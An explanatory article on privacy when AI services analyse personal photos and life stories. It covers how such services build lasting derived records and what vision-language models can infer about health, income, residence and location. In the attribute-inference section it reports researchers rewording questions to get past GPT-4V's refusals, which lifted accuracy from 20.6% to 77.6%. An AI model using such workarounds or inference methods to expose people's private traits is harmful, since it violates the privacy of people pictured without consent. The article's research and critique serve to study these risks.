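# Privacy and consent when AI systems analyse personal photos and life stories

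## What these systems do and whose privacy is at stake

Many AI products now work on personal photos, home videos and life stories. A user connects a phone's photo library, or talks for a few hours about childhood, marriage and work, and the software uses the material to answer questions, write a memoir, prompt memories or carry out tasks. To do this, it has to extract some facts, infer others and keep a record of both. The pictures and stories also include relatives, friends, colleagues and children, most of whom have no account with the company. Privacy questions therefore arise between the user and these people, as well as between the user and the company.

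### The products

The best-known products are assistants that connect to a photo library. Since January 2026, users have been able to link Gemini, Google's chatbot, to Google Photos, Gmail and other Google services. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the app, describes standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing his tyre size. Gemini supplied it, suggested all-weather tyres, referring to family road trips to Oklahoma it had found in Google Photos, and then took his licence plate number from another picture. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence* page, the beta is open to eligible adults worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

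Facebook, which Meta owns, has a more modest feature. With the user's permission, it searches the camera roll (all the photos and videos on a phone) for pictures worth posting. Meta promotes it in *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025) by saying that good moments get lost among screenshots and receipts, and that many people have no time to find them and make a collage. The feature began in the United States and Canada and later reached the EU and the UK (Meta, *Now Rolling Out*, 2026). Nguyen, Singh and colleagues report in *Personal AI Agent for Camera Roll VQA* (2026) that Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, can connect to personal albums. They want such assistants to answer questions ranging from the name of yesterday's food to "Am I losing weight in recent years?"

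Dazzle, a start-up that former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer launched in September 2026, looks for errands in users' camera rolls. Gerut (2026), in *Marissa Mayer*, reports her team's estimate that about 60% of a typical camera roll is worth sharing. The rest is "all the stuff we need to get done", such as a dentist's appointment card or a picture of football boots a child has outgrown. Dazzle passes these to AI and human agents, who act on them. The service is still invite-only but has already faced a public backlash. Hinchliffe (2026) covers the backlash and Mayer's reply in *Marissa Mayer’s AI backlash reveals a bigger question*.

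Memoir tools start from speech. Iloomi, which its maker calls a collaborative biographer, generates questions about a memory the user picks, such as a road trip with their father, and links people and details across every story the user has told. Remento is more like a gift, in that a customer pays for it and an older relative talks into a phone. The company then turns the recordings into a hardcover book with the relative's voice available on every page. In *A Mark Cuban-backed AI startup is helping families turn Thanksgiving conversations*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) places Remento in a new class of AI start-ups that preserve the memories of ageing relatives. These tools are useful because most people will never write a memoir, but many of them will happily talk.

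Reminiscence tools for older adults have a therapeutic purpose as well. Carers have long used old photographs to get people, including those with dementia, talking about the past, because they believe it lifts their mood and strengthens their sense of who they are. *Eye2Recall* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that automates part of this work. An eye tracker detects which part of an old photo the person is looking at, and a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, generates a question about that part. The researchers automated this because carers have little time and professional sessions are expensive.

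Han and colleagues took their photos from public archives. They left out sensitive images and pictures of clearly identifiable people who had not given permission. That avoids the problem of other people's faces, but participants will still talk about a husband or a sister when they reminisce. Commercial products draw more on a person's own history. LifeBio sells its LifeBio Memory app to individuals and to senior living communities, hospices and health plans, which can use a resident's recorded history and preferences to shape the care they give.

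Finally, AI journals make a diary searchable. Echologue users dictate notes about their day and can later ask questions about the whole journal, such as what the highlights of a trip to Barcelona were. A paper diary may contain the same answer, but its owner has to remember which year to look in.

### The parties

Marta, an invented customer, wants to make a family book. She connects 3,000 photos to an AI service, close to the roughly 3,139 on a typical phone in surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite. The photos show 120 recognisable people. Over several weeks she also records ten hours of memories for the book, including her brother's illness and her daughter's school years.

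Marta is the user, who opened the account and accepted the terms. In real products, the person who accepts the terms may not be the person whose life story is recorded. The relative who tells the stories for a Remento book needs no app or login, and LifeBio's subscriber may be a hospice.

The depicted persons are all the others who appear in a photo, a video or a story. They include Marta's brother, who appears in both the pictures and the recordings, and a child at the edge of a sports-day photo whom Marta could not name. On a help page for its subscribers, Google offers "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". An assistant with no information about Marta's relatives would be of little use for a family book, so information about them is part of what she is paying for.

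The app maker is the company that sells the service. It may build its own model or rent one from a model provider. According to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), for example, Meta lets selected partners' software send material to its model through a programming interface. If Marta's service works this way, her photos go to a company whose name she may never have noticed. Google is both app maker and model provider. Woodward presents this as an advantage because Google already holds the photos, so the user does not have to send them anywhere else.

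Both kinds of company also use contractors. Some own the servers, and others supply people who check the software's output or finish its work and may see the material itself. Companies differ considerably in how much human involvement they plan for. Dazzle's human agents are part of the product, whereas under Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, humans review responses only when the user gives feedback or, rarely, to deal with abuse or harm.

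### The basic terms

A photo assistant usually runs on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In Meta's example, a user photographs an airport snack shelf, and Meta AI identifies the snacks with the most protein and ranks them. The same ability works on other objects, so if a photo of Marta's brother in his kitchen showed a shelf of medicine boxes, the model could read those labels too.

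The system then stores some of what it makes from the originals. This derived record includes captions, transcripts, groups of pictures that show the same face, notes about the user, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images or text so that software can compare them to find similar items. The record is separate from the originals, so deleting a photo does not by itself delete its caption.

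Echologue's website shows a small example of a derived record. In the sample entry, the user describes a last day in Barcelona with someone called Leo and mentions having "felt lighter than I have in weeks". The app files Leo's name, the paella and the places under facts. It files "lighter" and "relaxed" under feelings, though the user never said "relaxed".

That last step is a small case of attribute inference, which means deducing a fact about a person that the material does not state. The fact may be a mood, as here, or an income, an illness or a religion. The deduction can be wrong. Woodward gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini may assume that the user loves golf, when they actually go for the sake of a son they love. He suggests that the user tell Gemini so. He adds that Gemini is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters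 such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks.

Telling the software about a mistake works well enough for users, who see its answers and can spot the error. It helps depicted persons much less. If the service wrongly notes that Marta's brother has stopped working, he wouldn't see the error because he doesn't use the service.

The legal vocabulary comes mostly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its central definitions are these:

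- **Personal data** means any information about a living person whom someone can identify, whether directly or by putting clues together. A photo with no name attached can count, and so can a false guess about somebody in it.
- **Special category data** is personal data that the GDPR protects more strictly. It covers health, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data, such as a face template, when the purpose is to identify someone. The account of the brother's illness belongs here.
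- **The controller** is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it carries the main legal duties. A company that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor.

In Marta's case, the app maker would normally be a controller and the model provider a processor. If the provider used her recordings for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use.

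### Control and context

The companies in this market mostly describe privacy as control. Meta assures Facebook users that "you're always in control of what you share". Dazzle lets customers grant full, partial or no access to their photos. Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, had already argued in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) that privacy is people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them.

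This account makes sense for Marta's own secrets, and the companies' settings give her a real choice. It becomes a problem when a photo includes someone else. If Marta wants the service to process a photo and her brother, who is also in it, does not, they can't both have their way, and only Marta can change the setting because it is on her phone.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a different account in her article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people who care about privacy want information to flow appropriately, and that neither secrecy nor control captures this. Each social setting has norms about who may share what information with whom, and she uses the term "contextual integrity" for information flowing according to those norms. For example, a patient who describes a symptom to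 a doctor expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist, but would be appalled if the doctor told the patient's employer.

On this view, a description of an information flow must specify five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which it passes from sender to recipient. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle. Examples include confidentiality, legal compulsion and the subject's consent, so her theory treats control as one possible condition among many. A change in any one of the five can be enough to breach a norm.

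Suppose Marta photographs a family dinner and sends the picture to the family's group chat. Her brother sits in the middle, with a pill organiser next to his plate. Nobody minds, because everyone in the chat knows he is ill. Months later, the photo goes to the AI service with the other 2,999.

| | In the family chat | In the AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Marta | Marta |
| Recipient | Her relatives | The app maker, perhaps also a model provider and contractors |
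| Subject | Her brother, among others | Her brother, among others |
| Type of information | A picture of a pleasant evening | The picture, a caption, a date and place, and possibly an inference about his health |
| Condition | The family keeps it to itself | The service's terms, which Marta accepted |

The photo, its sender and its subject are the same in both columns, but the recipient, the type of information and the condition differ. The brother let his sister take a picture for the family, which does not mean he agreed to let a company's model process it. On Nissenbaum's account, the new flow breaches the norm under which he sat for the photo, even if no employee looks at the picture and nobody leaks it.

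Nissenbaum treats a breach of this kind as a strong warning, then asks whether the new flow serves the people and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Marta has a decent case, since the book is for the family and her brother may be delighted with it. She could also point out that strangers have handled family pictures ever since people began taking film to a shop. But the shop only developed the film and handed over the prints, whereas the AI system captions every photo, sorts the faces and keeps an index that someone could later use to find out about her brother's weight.

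The theory also faces fair objections. Norms about AI and family albums are new, and even cousins may disagree about them. Nissenbaum acknowledged that starting from existing norms creates a presumption in favour of the status quo, which is one reason her theory needs the second look. It is also unclear how to turn "appropriate flow" into a phone setting, whereas control is easy to turn into one. But a setting on Marta's phone cannot record what her brother wants, even though the recordings include details of his illness.

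## How photos and stories are turned into a searchable record

Before an AI service can answer Marta's questions, it goes through her photos and recordings and writes and stores notes on each one. When she asks something, it searches the notes first and opens the originals only if it needs more detail. The published research systems mostly work this way, and Google's descriptions of its products suggest a similar design.

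### Why the software keeps notes

The main reason is that photos take up much more of a language model's input than captions do. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they turn images into tokens too. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that one high-definition photo takes 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. At that rate, Marta's 3,000 photos would take 3 to 9 million tokens, while their captions would take 300,000 if each were 100 tokens long. Gemini 3 can take in 1 million tokens at once, and Google writes in *building personal intelligence* that a user's emails and photos often exceed that limit by orders of magnitude.

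The service has to write the captions only once, whereas even a model that could take in the whole album would have to process it again for every question. Reprocessing the album is slow and expensive, and models get worse at finding details as the input grows.

Captions lose detail, however. Nguyen and colleagues collected 31,476 photos from 50 people's albums and had annotators write 2,500 questions about them, each with three possible answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 76.5% correctly when it received every photo in an album. With only the captions, it used about a fifth of the tokens, but its score fell to 63.4%. It scored highest, at 86.4%, when it received only the photos that contained the answer. A service therefore has good reason to keep both the captions and the original photos, and to use the captions to find the relevant photos.

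### Turning each item into text

*OmniQuery* (Li, Zhang and Ma, 2025) describes an early prototype that answers questions about the photos, screenshots and videos on a person's phone. The paper gives enough detail to follow each step.

People often take the same picture several times, so OmniQuery first compares embeddings to find near-duplicates and merges them. As a shortcut, the prototype takes only ten frames from each video, all from the first ten seconds. It then gets the time and place from the metadata that a phone saves with each file. If the place is missing, some software can estimate it. Google requires users to turn on a setting called "Estimate missing locations" before Gemini can personalise its answers with their photos.

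Next, character recognition copies out any text in the picture. In *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), ten volunteers each checked 200 of their own photos, and a median of 17% contained readable text. Owners want to find some of this text again, such as a driving licence number.

For videos, a speech-recognition model writes a transcript. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes invents words when nobody is speaking, so they had a second model check its output. A memoir service also starts by transcribing speech, whether the customer has talked freely or answered an AI interviewer's questions.

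A vision-language model then writes a caption and labels the people, objects, surroundings and activity. The system starts making inferences at this stage, before anyone has asked a question. For example, OmniQuery infers from a photo of a sign with a conference's Wi-Fi details that the owner is probably attending the conference. Li and colleagues left out emotions because they thought these were too subjective to infer without the user's help.

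Nguyen and colleagues make the captions more personal by giving their captioning model a profile photo of the owner and the three previous pictures, and having it write in the first person. "A selfie of a woman and a man" can then become "me taking selfie with my partner". If the model cannot tell who somebody is, it may use neutral words or a guess such as "my friend". These guesses make the record easier to search, because people ask about their partner and their friends. But replacing the personal captions with generic ones lowered the system's score only from about 4.2 to 4.0 out of 10.

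Finally, the software turns the text into embeddings, so that a search for "party" can also find a photo labelled "dancing". It could instead embed the image directly, without a caption. Shih, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Visual Lifelog Retrieval through Captioning-Enhanced Interpretation*, using about 63,000 images from one person's wearable camera. With the best caption method, 73% of the top ten results were correct, against 58% with the best direct method. However, they used only ten queries. Several of the caption methods also scored below 58%, so the advantage depends heavily on which model writes the captions.

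### Joining items into events

A caption for each photo is not enough to answer most of the questions people ask. Li and colleagues ran a diary study in which 29 people spent a month noting down questions about their past that they really wanted answered. Of the 299 questions collected, only 75 could have been answered by a single photo or video. Most of the others also needed context such as a time, a place or an event. One participant, for example, wanted to know who had been skiing with them at last year's lab retreat. People can think of a photo as being from a lab retreat even if nothing in the photo shows that.

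The researchers used these questions to build a taxonomy of the context a system needs. Atomic context is what software can usually get from one item, such as its time, place, people or activity. Composite context combines several of these details into an event, such as a "lab retreat" for a February outing to Lake Tahoe with colleagues. Semantic knowledge covers general facts about the owner, such as how often he goes to the gym.

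OmniQuery finds events by using the fact that photos of the same event tend to be close together in time. It gives a language model the notes from a seven-day window and prompts it to list the events, with the dates and photos that belong to each. Then it moves the window forward by four days and repeats this. The three-day overlap makes it less likely that a weekend trip will be split between windows. The software merges duplicates and joins the pieces of longer events.

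The model also lists general facts about the owner for each window. Li and colleagues give the example of several grocery receipts that all include lactose-free milk, from which the model could infer that the owner may be lactose intolerant. Even if the owner photographed the receipts for an expense claim, the software stores the inference as a separate entry that can be used to answer later questions about food or health.

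Ten people in their twenties tested OmniQuery by loading about 1,000 files each, after removing anything they considered sensitive. They asked 137 questions and rated answers from OmniQuery and a plain retrieval system, without knowing which system had written each answer. The plain system had captions, times and places but no events or general facts. Participants judged 71.5% of OmniQuery's answers at least mostly correct, compared with 43.1% for the plain system. The gap was wider for questions that needed context (69.0% against 38.9%) than for direct ones (83.3% against 62.5%), which suggests that linking the photos together accounts for much of the improvement. But the files covered only one to four months, and an album covering twenty years would be harder to search.

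More recent designs keep the event layer but build it differently. Nguyen and colleagues' software goes through the album in date order. For each photo, a model either starts a new event, updates the summary of the current one, or adds the photo without changing the summary. This lets a long holiday remain one event without a fixed window. *PhotoBench* (2026), a test of photo search, likewise builds a profile of every photo in real albums, combining its content, time and place with social cues and the events it belongs to.

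### Linking people and facts

OmniQuery had no face recognition, so it failed when a participant asked where they had travelled with two friends. Commercial photo libraries such as Google Photos measure each face and group similar ones, but this does not identify anyone by name.

Yan and colleagues show how a system could work out a person's name. In their example, a restaurant booking on the owner's phone contains the name Darius Campbell but no picture. Two months later, an unnamed man appears at dinner with the owner, and then repeatedly at weekends and family gatherings. He later appears in a photo with a card reading "Happy Birthday Darius". No single picture gives both his full name and his relationship to the owner, but the pictures and booking together suggest that he is Darius Campbell and the owner's partner.

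Turning photos and stories into a searchable record is still difficult to do reliably. Yan and colleagues built albums for 50 invented people and tested several systems on them. Their own system, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, performed best overall. It discovered 48% of the people in the owners' lives and matched 56% of those to the right face. Its score for identifying people fell to zero when the researchers removed either the faces or the text. A user can make the match in seconds by typing a name under a face, which is one reason photo apps ask for names.

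The researchers used invented albums because real ones are too private to publish. They also asked each of the ten volunteers to list 12 facts about themselves that their own albums could support. Of these 120 facts, 101 needed more than two photos, and 94 relied on evidence the volunteers considered sensitive. Ten people are too few to describe albums in general, but these facts suggest that deleting one embarrassing photo might not remove the fact it helped to establish.

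Some systems store such facts in a personal knowledge graph, a network of short statements that each link two things. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Graph-Empowered Large Language Model for Proactive Information Access*, build one from written life stories. The sentence "me and my girlfriend went to the zoo" becomes a subject ("me and my girlfriend"), a predicate ("went to") and an object ("the zoo"). Their system then compares a later account of the same experience with the first. It should add new details to the graph, such as spiders and scorpions at the zoo, and offer a reminder of any the writer leaves out, such as the seals.

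The system should also point out contradictions, for example when someone who first wrote "the middle of July" later says the visit was in April or June. It recognised 86% of the forgotten events but only one of the 24 contradictions. A memoir service with the same weakness would be good at collecting details about Marta's family but would often miss contradictions between those details.

Graphs can also come from photos. *Life-Bench* (Hu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) first records the people and pets in the owner's life and how they are related. A model then goes through the photos and connects those people to events, dates, places, activities and objects. Every statement in the graph links to the photos it came from. To find out what a woman's son wore on a certain day, the software follows the graph from the woman to her son, finds the event on that date and opens the linked photo.

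Using the graph gave correct answers to 56% of questions overall, more than the other retrieval methods Hu and colleagues tried, but to only about 20% of questions about how often something happened. Those tests used a fairly small model, but a stronger one that received the owner's whole history still got only 38% of the counting questions right. If Marta asked how often her brother had been drinking at family parties, she should not trust the number much.

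### Answering a question

Nguyen and colleagues designed a system that keeps three linked layers: the original photos, a caption for each, and summaries of the events. A language model has five tools for using them: it can search the text by meaning, look for an exact word, filter by date or place, read a full entry or examine the photos themselves. If someone asks what they ate after watching a Space Shuttle launch, the model might search for the launch, list the photos taken later that day and open the one of a meal. Examining photos takes the most computation, so the model can do it at most five times per question, with up to six photos each time.

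This system answered 70.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better when given all the photos, but it used about 750,000 tokens per question, compared with about 3,200 for this system. The task was much harder without the answer options, and the system averaged 4.1 out of 10. In nearly a quarter of the errors analysed, it had found the right photo but answered from the notes without opening it. If a caption is wrong or incomplete, the answer may therefore be wrong even when the photo itself shows the right one.

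When Nguyen and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro but kept the notes the older model had written, the score rose from 4.1 to 5.8. A stored record can thus reveal more as models improve, even if the user never adds another photo. An open model running on the user's own computer scored almost as high as OpenAI's older GPT-4o, so such a system does not have to send the album to a company.

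A model can also add new inferences when it answers questions. Li and colleagues instructed their model to make a reasonable inference if the notes did not contain the answer. When one participant asked about recent social events, the model included a museum visit on the grounds that people are likely to go to museums with others, but the participant had gone alone.

### What companies disclose

Unlike the research systems, the commercial ones mostly aren't open to inspection, but Google has explained part of its approach. Google's *Ask Photos* introduces a feature that answers questions about a user's photo library. Gemini plans a search using names, places, dates and descriptions, analyses the results, reads any text in the images and writes an answer. It can also save a user's corrections. According to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, the first page of results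 is usually enough for a simple search such as "beach", while Gemini keeps working in the background on harder ones.

Google's privacy page for these features gives more detail about what the company derives from the photos. Google may guess the ages and locations of the people who appear most often, and may infer "insights related to your life". Users can add relationships between people and keep a "Remember List" of facts. According to the page, the report Google receives when a user sends feedback can include AI-generated descriptions of individual photos, short summaries of albums and estimated information about the people in them. Google therefore evidently produces at least some of the same kinds of notes as the research systems.

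The record extends beyond the photo app. When a user connects Google Photos to Gemini, Google provides the photos and videos along with "insights derived from these". Google's privacy notice for the Gemini app, updated on 26 October 2026, lists chat summaries and personalised insights among the data Google collects. But when a user asks Gemini to find photos in a connected gallery, the results come directly from the gallery app, according to a Google help page. This suggests that the main photo index stays in the gallery and that Gemini holds a second, smaller record of information drawn from it.

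Google's privacy page for Photos doesn't specify whether the company captions every picture in advance or only those that a search turns up, or whether it organises what it infers about relatives into a knowledge graph. The memoir apps are even harder to assess from outside. Iloomi, for example, could link a user's stories with a graph or with an ordinary search over transcripts. The difference is considerable for Marta's brother, because a graph would keep a ready-made list of statements under his name, whereas a search would have to assemble them each time somebody asked.

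### One birthday photo

Suppose one of Marta's photos shows her brother, Tomas, in his kitchen in March 2025. The cake in front of him is iced with "Happy 50th Tomas", and a box of metformin, a diabetes drug, is on the shelf behind him. In a recording, Marta says, "That was Tomas's fiftieth, just after he got ill," but she doesn't name the illness.

The table is an invented example of what a service could produce by combining the published methods. No company is known to use exactly this design. The last column assumes Marta deletes the photo from her album but keeps the recording and the other pictures from that evening. "Unless erased too" means the record comes from this photo alone and will remain until the service removes it separately.

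| Data | Example | Survives deletion of the photo? |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | The image file | No |
| Copied metadata | Date, time, Tomas's address, phone model | Unless erased too |
| Text in the image | "Happy 50th Tomas", "metformin" | Unless erased too |
| Caption | "My brother with his birthday cake in his kitchen" | Unless erased too |
| Embeddings of the photo and caption | Two lists of numbers | Unless erased too |
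| Face measurements | Numbers describing Tomas's face in this photo | Unless erased too |
| Named face group | Marta's other pictures of the same man, labelled "Tomas" | Yes |
| Event summary | "Tomas's 50th birthday", with the other photos | Yes |
| Recording, transcript and its embedding | Marta's sentence | Yes |
| Graph statement about the birthday | Tomas – turned – 50 | Yes |
| Graph statement about the box | Tomas – has – metformin | Unless erased too |
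| Inference | "Tomas was probably diagnosed with diabetes in early 2025" | Depends on the service |
| Earlier answers | A chat in which Marta asked about Tomas's health | Yes |

When a photo is deleted, the notes made from it remain unless they are erased too. A well-designed service could find most of them, because systems like those of Nguyen and Hu keep links between the notes and the photos. Even then, Google warns that deleting a picture from Google Photos may not affect Gemini until days later.

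The inference about diabetes is harder to deal with because it has two sources. The box suggests the disease, and Marta's sentence suggests when it began. If she deletes the photo because Tomas is embarrassed about the box, her sentence still supports the claim that he became ill that spring. The company would have to decide whether to delete, rewrite or keep the inference. The inference may also have been wrong from the start, since the tablets could belong to Tomas's wife.

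## What models can infer from personal photos and videos

Character recognition can read the word "metformin" on the box in the photo of Tomas's kitchen shelf. The word "diabetes" appears nowhere in the photo, but a model can infer that Tomas has it because doctors prescribe metformin mainly for type 2 diabetes and people tend to keep their medicines in their own kitchens. Anyone who opens the photo can check the word on the box, but only Tomas or his doctor can confirm the inference.

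*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, picked out a tax form in a picture of a kitchen and read the name of the state, Colorado. It also recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, a Wisconsin football team, on the wall of a student's room and inferred that the student's home was in Wisconsin. That conclusion is only probable, because the team has fans elsewhere.

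Inferring income from a photo of a kitchen takes several steps. The model recognises an oven, estimates its price, links that price to a type of household and picks an income bracket. Any step can fail. The kitchen may belong to a landlord or to the user's parents, or the family may have spent an inheritance on it. These possible errors help explain why models usually do worse on income than on any other attribute.

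### Photos without people

Tömekçe and colleagues collected pictures posted on Reddit, a discussion site where most users go by pseudonyms. They favoured pictures without people, such as bedrooms and travel shots. They labelled each picture with whatever they could work out about where it was taken and about the poster's home, age, sex, job, income, education and marital status, searching the web where necessary. They discarded any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted, which left 554. They then asked seven models to infer the same facts from the pictures alone.

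GPT-4V got 77.6% of the labels right, the best open model 66.4% and the weakest 53.3%. GPT-4V scored 88.9% on labels from the few pictures that showed a hand, a reflection or some other part of a person, and 76.4% on the rest, so staying out of the frame gives a photographer only limited protection. The models ranked in nearly the same order on a general test of visual reasoning, so the researchers concluded that more capable models would infer more. Staff took about 40 hours to label the pictures, at a cost of $1,400, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12. Before such models, most albums were fairly safe because nobody would spend hours studying them.

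The model recovered 77.6% of the facts that a human had already inferred. Photos from which the researchers could infer nothing received no label, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary photo reveals something. The comments could rule out a label but did not have to confirm it, so the test partly measures whether the model and the researchers make the same guesses, especially about income.

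The wording of the questions also made a large difference. When the researchers asked plainly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the time and got 20.6% right. After they reworded the questions to get past the refusals, it got 77.6% right.

GPT-4V's scores also varied widely around the average, with 94.5% on sex, 87.0% on place of residence and 46.3% on income. A residence answer counted as correct if it named the right country. The score fell to 58.4% when the model also had to match the state or city where the label gave one. The result for sex came mostly from pictures with nobody in them, so the model was presumably relying on associations between sex and belongings, which would lead it to mislabel a man with an untypical bedroom.

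In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 8,000 images and asked whether each of 67 attributes was visible. For age, the models had to decide whether a photo showed someone's age group, but did not have to identify the group. The models agreed most on age group, gender, hair colour, the presence of spectators and partly visible faces.

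Agreement between models was weak evidence that they were right. The researchers took cases where all three models had found an attribute and the original human labeller had not, and rechecked 50 images for each of the five attributes. The models were right in 64% of cases for age group and 70% for spectators, but only 18% for gender and 22% for hair colour. They had often found these attributes in statues, dolls and drawings. A company that accepted every fact on which several models agreed would accept such errors too. The human labels also had errors, since each labeller had worked through roughly 7,000 images alone and missed things that were plainly there.

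### Everyday videos

Unlike a photo, a video shows movement and the order of events. For *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 videos of daily life from 58 people in China, who had already published them on sites such as Bilibili and TikTok. Half were shorter than 26 seconds. Seven models and 60 human judges tried to infer each contributor's gender, age, education, marital status, income, place of residence and occupation. Both the models and the judges could answer "unknown". The researchers compared their answers with the contributors' own details.

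The models used the order in which things were filmed. In one example, a contributor filmed a shopping mall's air-conditioning equipment, moving from one part of the system to the next. The model inferred that the contributor was a male engineer aged 26 to 35, and estimated his income at 8,000 to 12,000 yuan a month because he was in an expensive mall but bought no luxuries. From another video, a slow shot of stone railings and reflections on water, it inferred that the person filming was a female student. It concluded that she was single because no companion appeared.

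The models often declined to answer and the judges almost never did, so the figures support a more modest claim than the "superhuman" ability Zhang and colleagues describe. The table covers the six attributes on which the judges always answered, and gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, which the researchers used for most of their experiments. The last column multiplies the two before it.

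| Attribute | Human judges correct | Model correct when it answered | Share of videos it answered | Model correct out of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 79% | 74% | 59% |
| Age | 56% | 50% | 81% | 40% |
| Education | 38% | 36% | 71% | 25% |
| Marital status | 48% | 67% | 37% | 24% |
| Income | 23% | 18% | 74% | 14% |
| Occupation | 30% | 35% | 76% | 27% |

The judges did better on every row when accuracy was calculated over all the videos. Accuracy on income was close to that of random guessing among the study's six brackets. Other models' scores also fall when calculated this way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from sampled frames, was right about occupation in 68% of the videos it answered for, but it answered for only 43% of them, so its overall accuracy was about 29%, much the same as the judges'. The highest occupation score the researchers mention, 76.9%, came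 from a model that answered in only 3.5% of cases.

However, knowing when to answer is useful in itself. The judges' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right, so letting them skip the hard videos would probably not have helped them much. A company that wants to advertise to engineers can use the 43% of cases in which the model gives an answer and ignore the rest, because it doesn't need to know everyone's job.

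People reveal more about themselves when they appear in their own videos. Average accuracy was about 12% when a person was visible for less than a fifth of the running time, and rose to 39% as that share increased. GPT-4V scored 76.4% on photos without people, but the two results are not directly comparable. Tömekçe and colleagues kept only facts that somebody could infer, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted every contributor's age and income, whether or not the video contained a clue. An ordinary album is more like the second case.

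The evidence that video reveals more than still images is weaker than the paper suggests. When the researchers shuffled the frames, accuracy on marital status fell from 72% to 61%, which they take as a sign that the model follows how people interact over time. But across the full, shuffled and single-image versions, the difference was statistically significant only for age and location, and the model identified location slightly better from single images than from the full video.

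It is hard to say how these results carry over to a private camera roll. The contributors had chosen to publish their videos and knew the study's purpose when they picked which ones to submit, so they may have held back the revealing ones. Marta's camera roll also contains everything she decided not to post. But it is also full of screenshots and pictures of other people's children, and a model could easily attribute a friend's house or job to her. The study also left out sound, so the models had no speech to analyse.

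### Health and religion

The inferences that matter most in law are the hardest to study. Tömekçe and colleagues left out mental health and race for ethical reasons, and the video study did not test health or religion. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the ethical problem by building a benchmark, PRISM, of just over 500 fictional social media users. A language model wrote each user's profile, with 12 attributes including health and religion, and then wrote life events and posts to match. An image generator made the pictures.

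Six models then tried to recover the attributes from the posts and pictures, and two AI judges scored their answers from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini, the strongest overall, scored 99.8 on sex, 78.4 on occupation, 59.1 on religion and 50.7 on health. No model scored above 5.4 on income.

The researchers ran the test again with the text alone, which shows how much the pictures contributed. The models' average score for age rose from about 7 to 44 when they could see the pictures. Gemini's score for health rose from 38.8 to 50.7, but its score for religion rose only from 54.7 to 59.1, so most of the information about religion in this test was in what people wrote.

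Twenty computer science students also tried a sample of the profiles, with help from search engines and AI tools. They averaged 37 and took 486 minutes, while Gemini averaged 54 and took 196 minutes. But Gemini and the students tied on health and sex, and the students did better than every model on education and relationships.

We can probably conclude little from this about real illness, because the software wrote each person's life events from the profile and so tended to put a trace of the illness into the posts. Many people with diabetes never photograph anything that hints at it. Models may also find it easier to pick up clues that another model created, and one of the two judges, GPT-4o, was among the six models tested. PRISM makes it plausible that a model can infer health and religion from ordinary-looking posts, but Marta can't use it to estimate how often a service would be right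 about Tomas.

None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier model on income, health or occupation, and Hrynenko and colleagues used small models from earlier years. Newer models can read smaller print and draw on more knowledge of the world, so scores for occupation and residence have probably gone up. Scores for income may have risen less, since a photo of an ordinary kitchen gives even a better model little evidence of what the household earns.

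### Where someone took the photo

A model may be able to work out where a photo was taken from what is in the picture, even after someone has removed the GPS coordinates. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report from a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that widely accessible tools can now do this. The report acknowledges uses in investigative journalism and robotics, but identifies risks of covert surveillance, of strangers exposing somebody's whereabouts, and of companies selling the locations they infer.

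Models are close to the best humans at naming the country where a photo was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess their location from Google Street View. OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right country for 88.4% of the scenes and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for 90.4%. Three expert players, one of them the reigning world champion, scored between 90.0% and 97.3%. The experts relied most on roadside objects such as poles and bollards, followed by vegetation and architecture.

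A country is much less precise than an address. Street View is also an easier test than a family album in some respects, because every scene is outdoors and players get clues from the car that carries the camera. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes a set of test photos that is closer to ordinary life. It has 525 outdoor pictures, including 150 residential scenes and 95 centred on people, and its makers removed anything resembling a landmark. But the set has no indoor photos, and many of Marta's pictures show a table, a sofa and some relatives.

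*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent models of any of these studies. It reports a flaw in the benchmarks that researchers have used to rank location tools. Specialised tools learn from a large collection of photos with known coordinates, or search it for a match. In four of the five benchmarks audited, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from photographers who also had pictures in that collection. A tool could therefore identify the place by recognising the photographer's camera, habits or usual locations.

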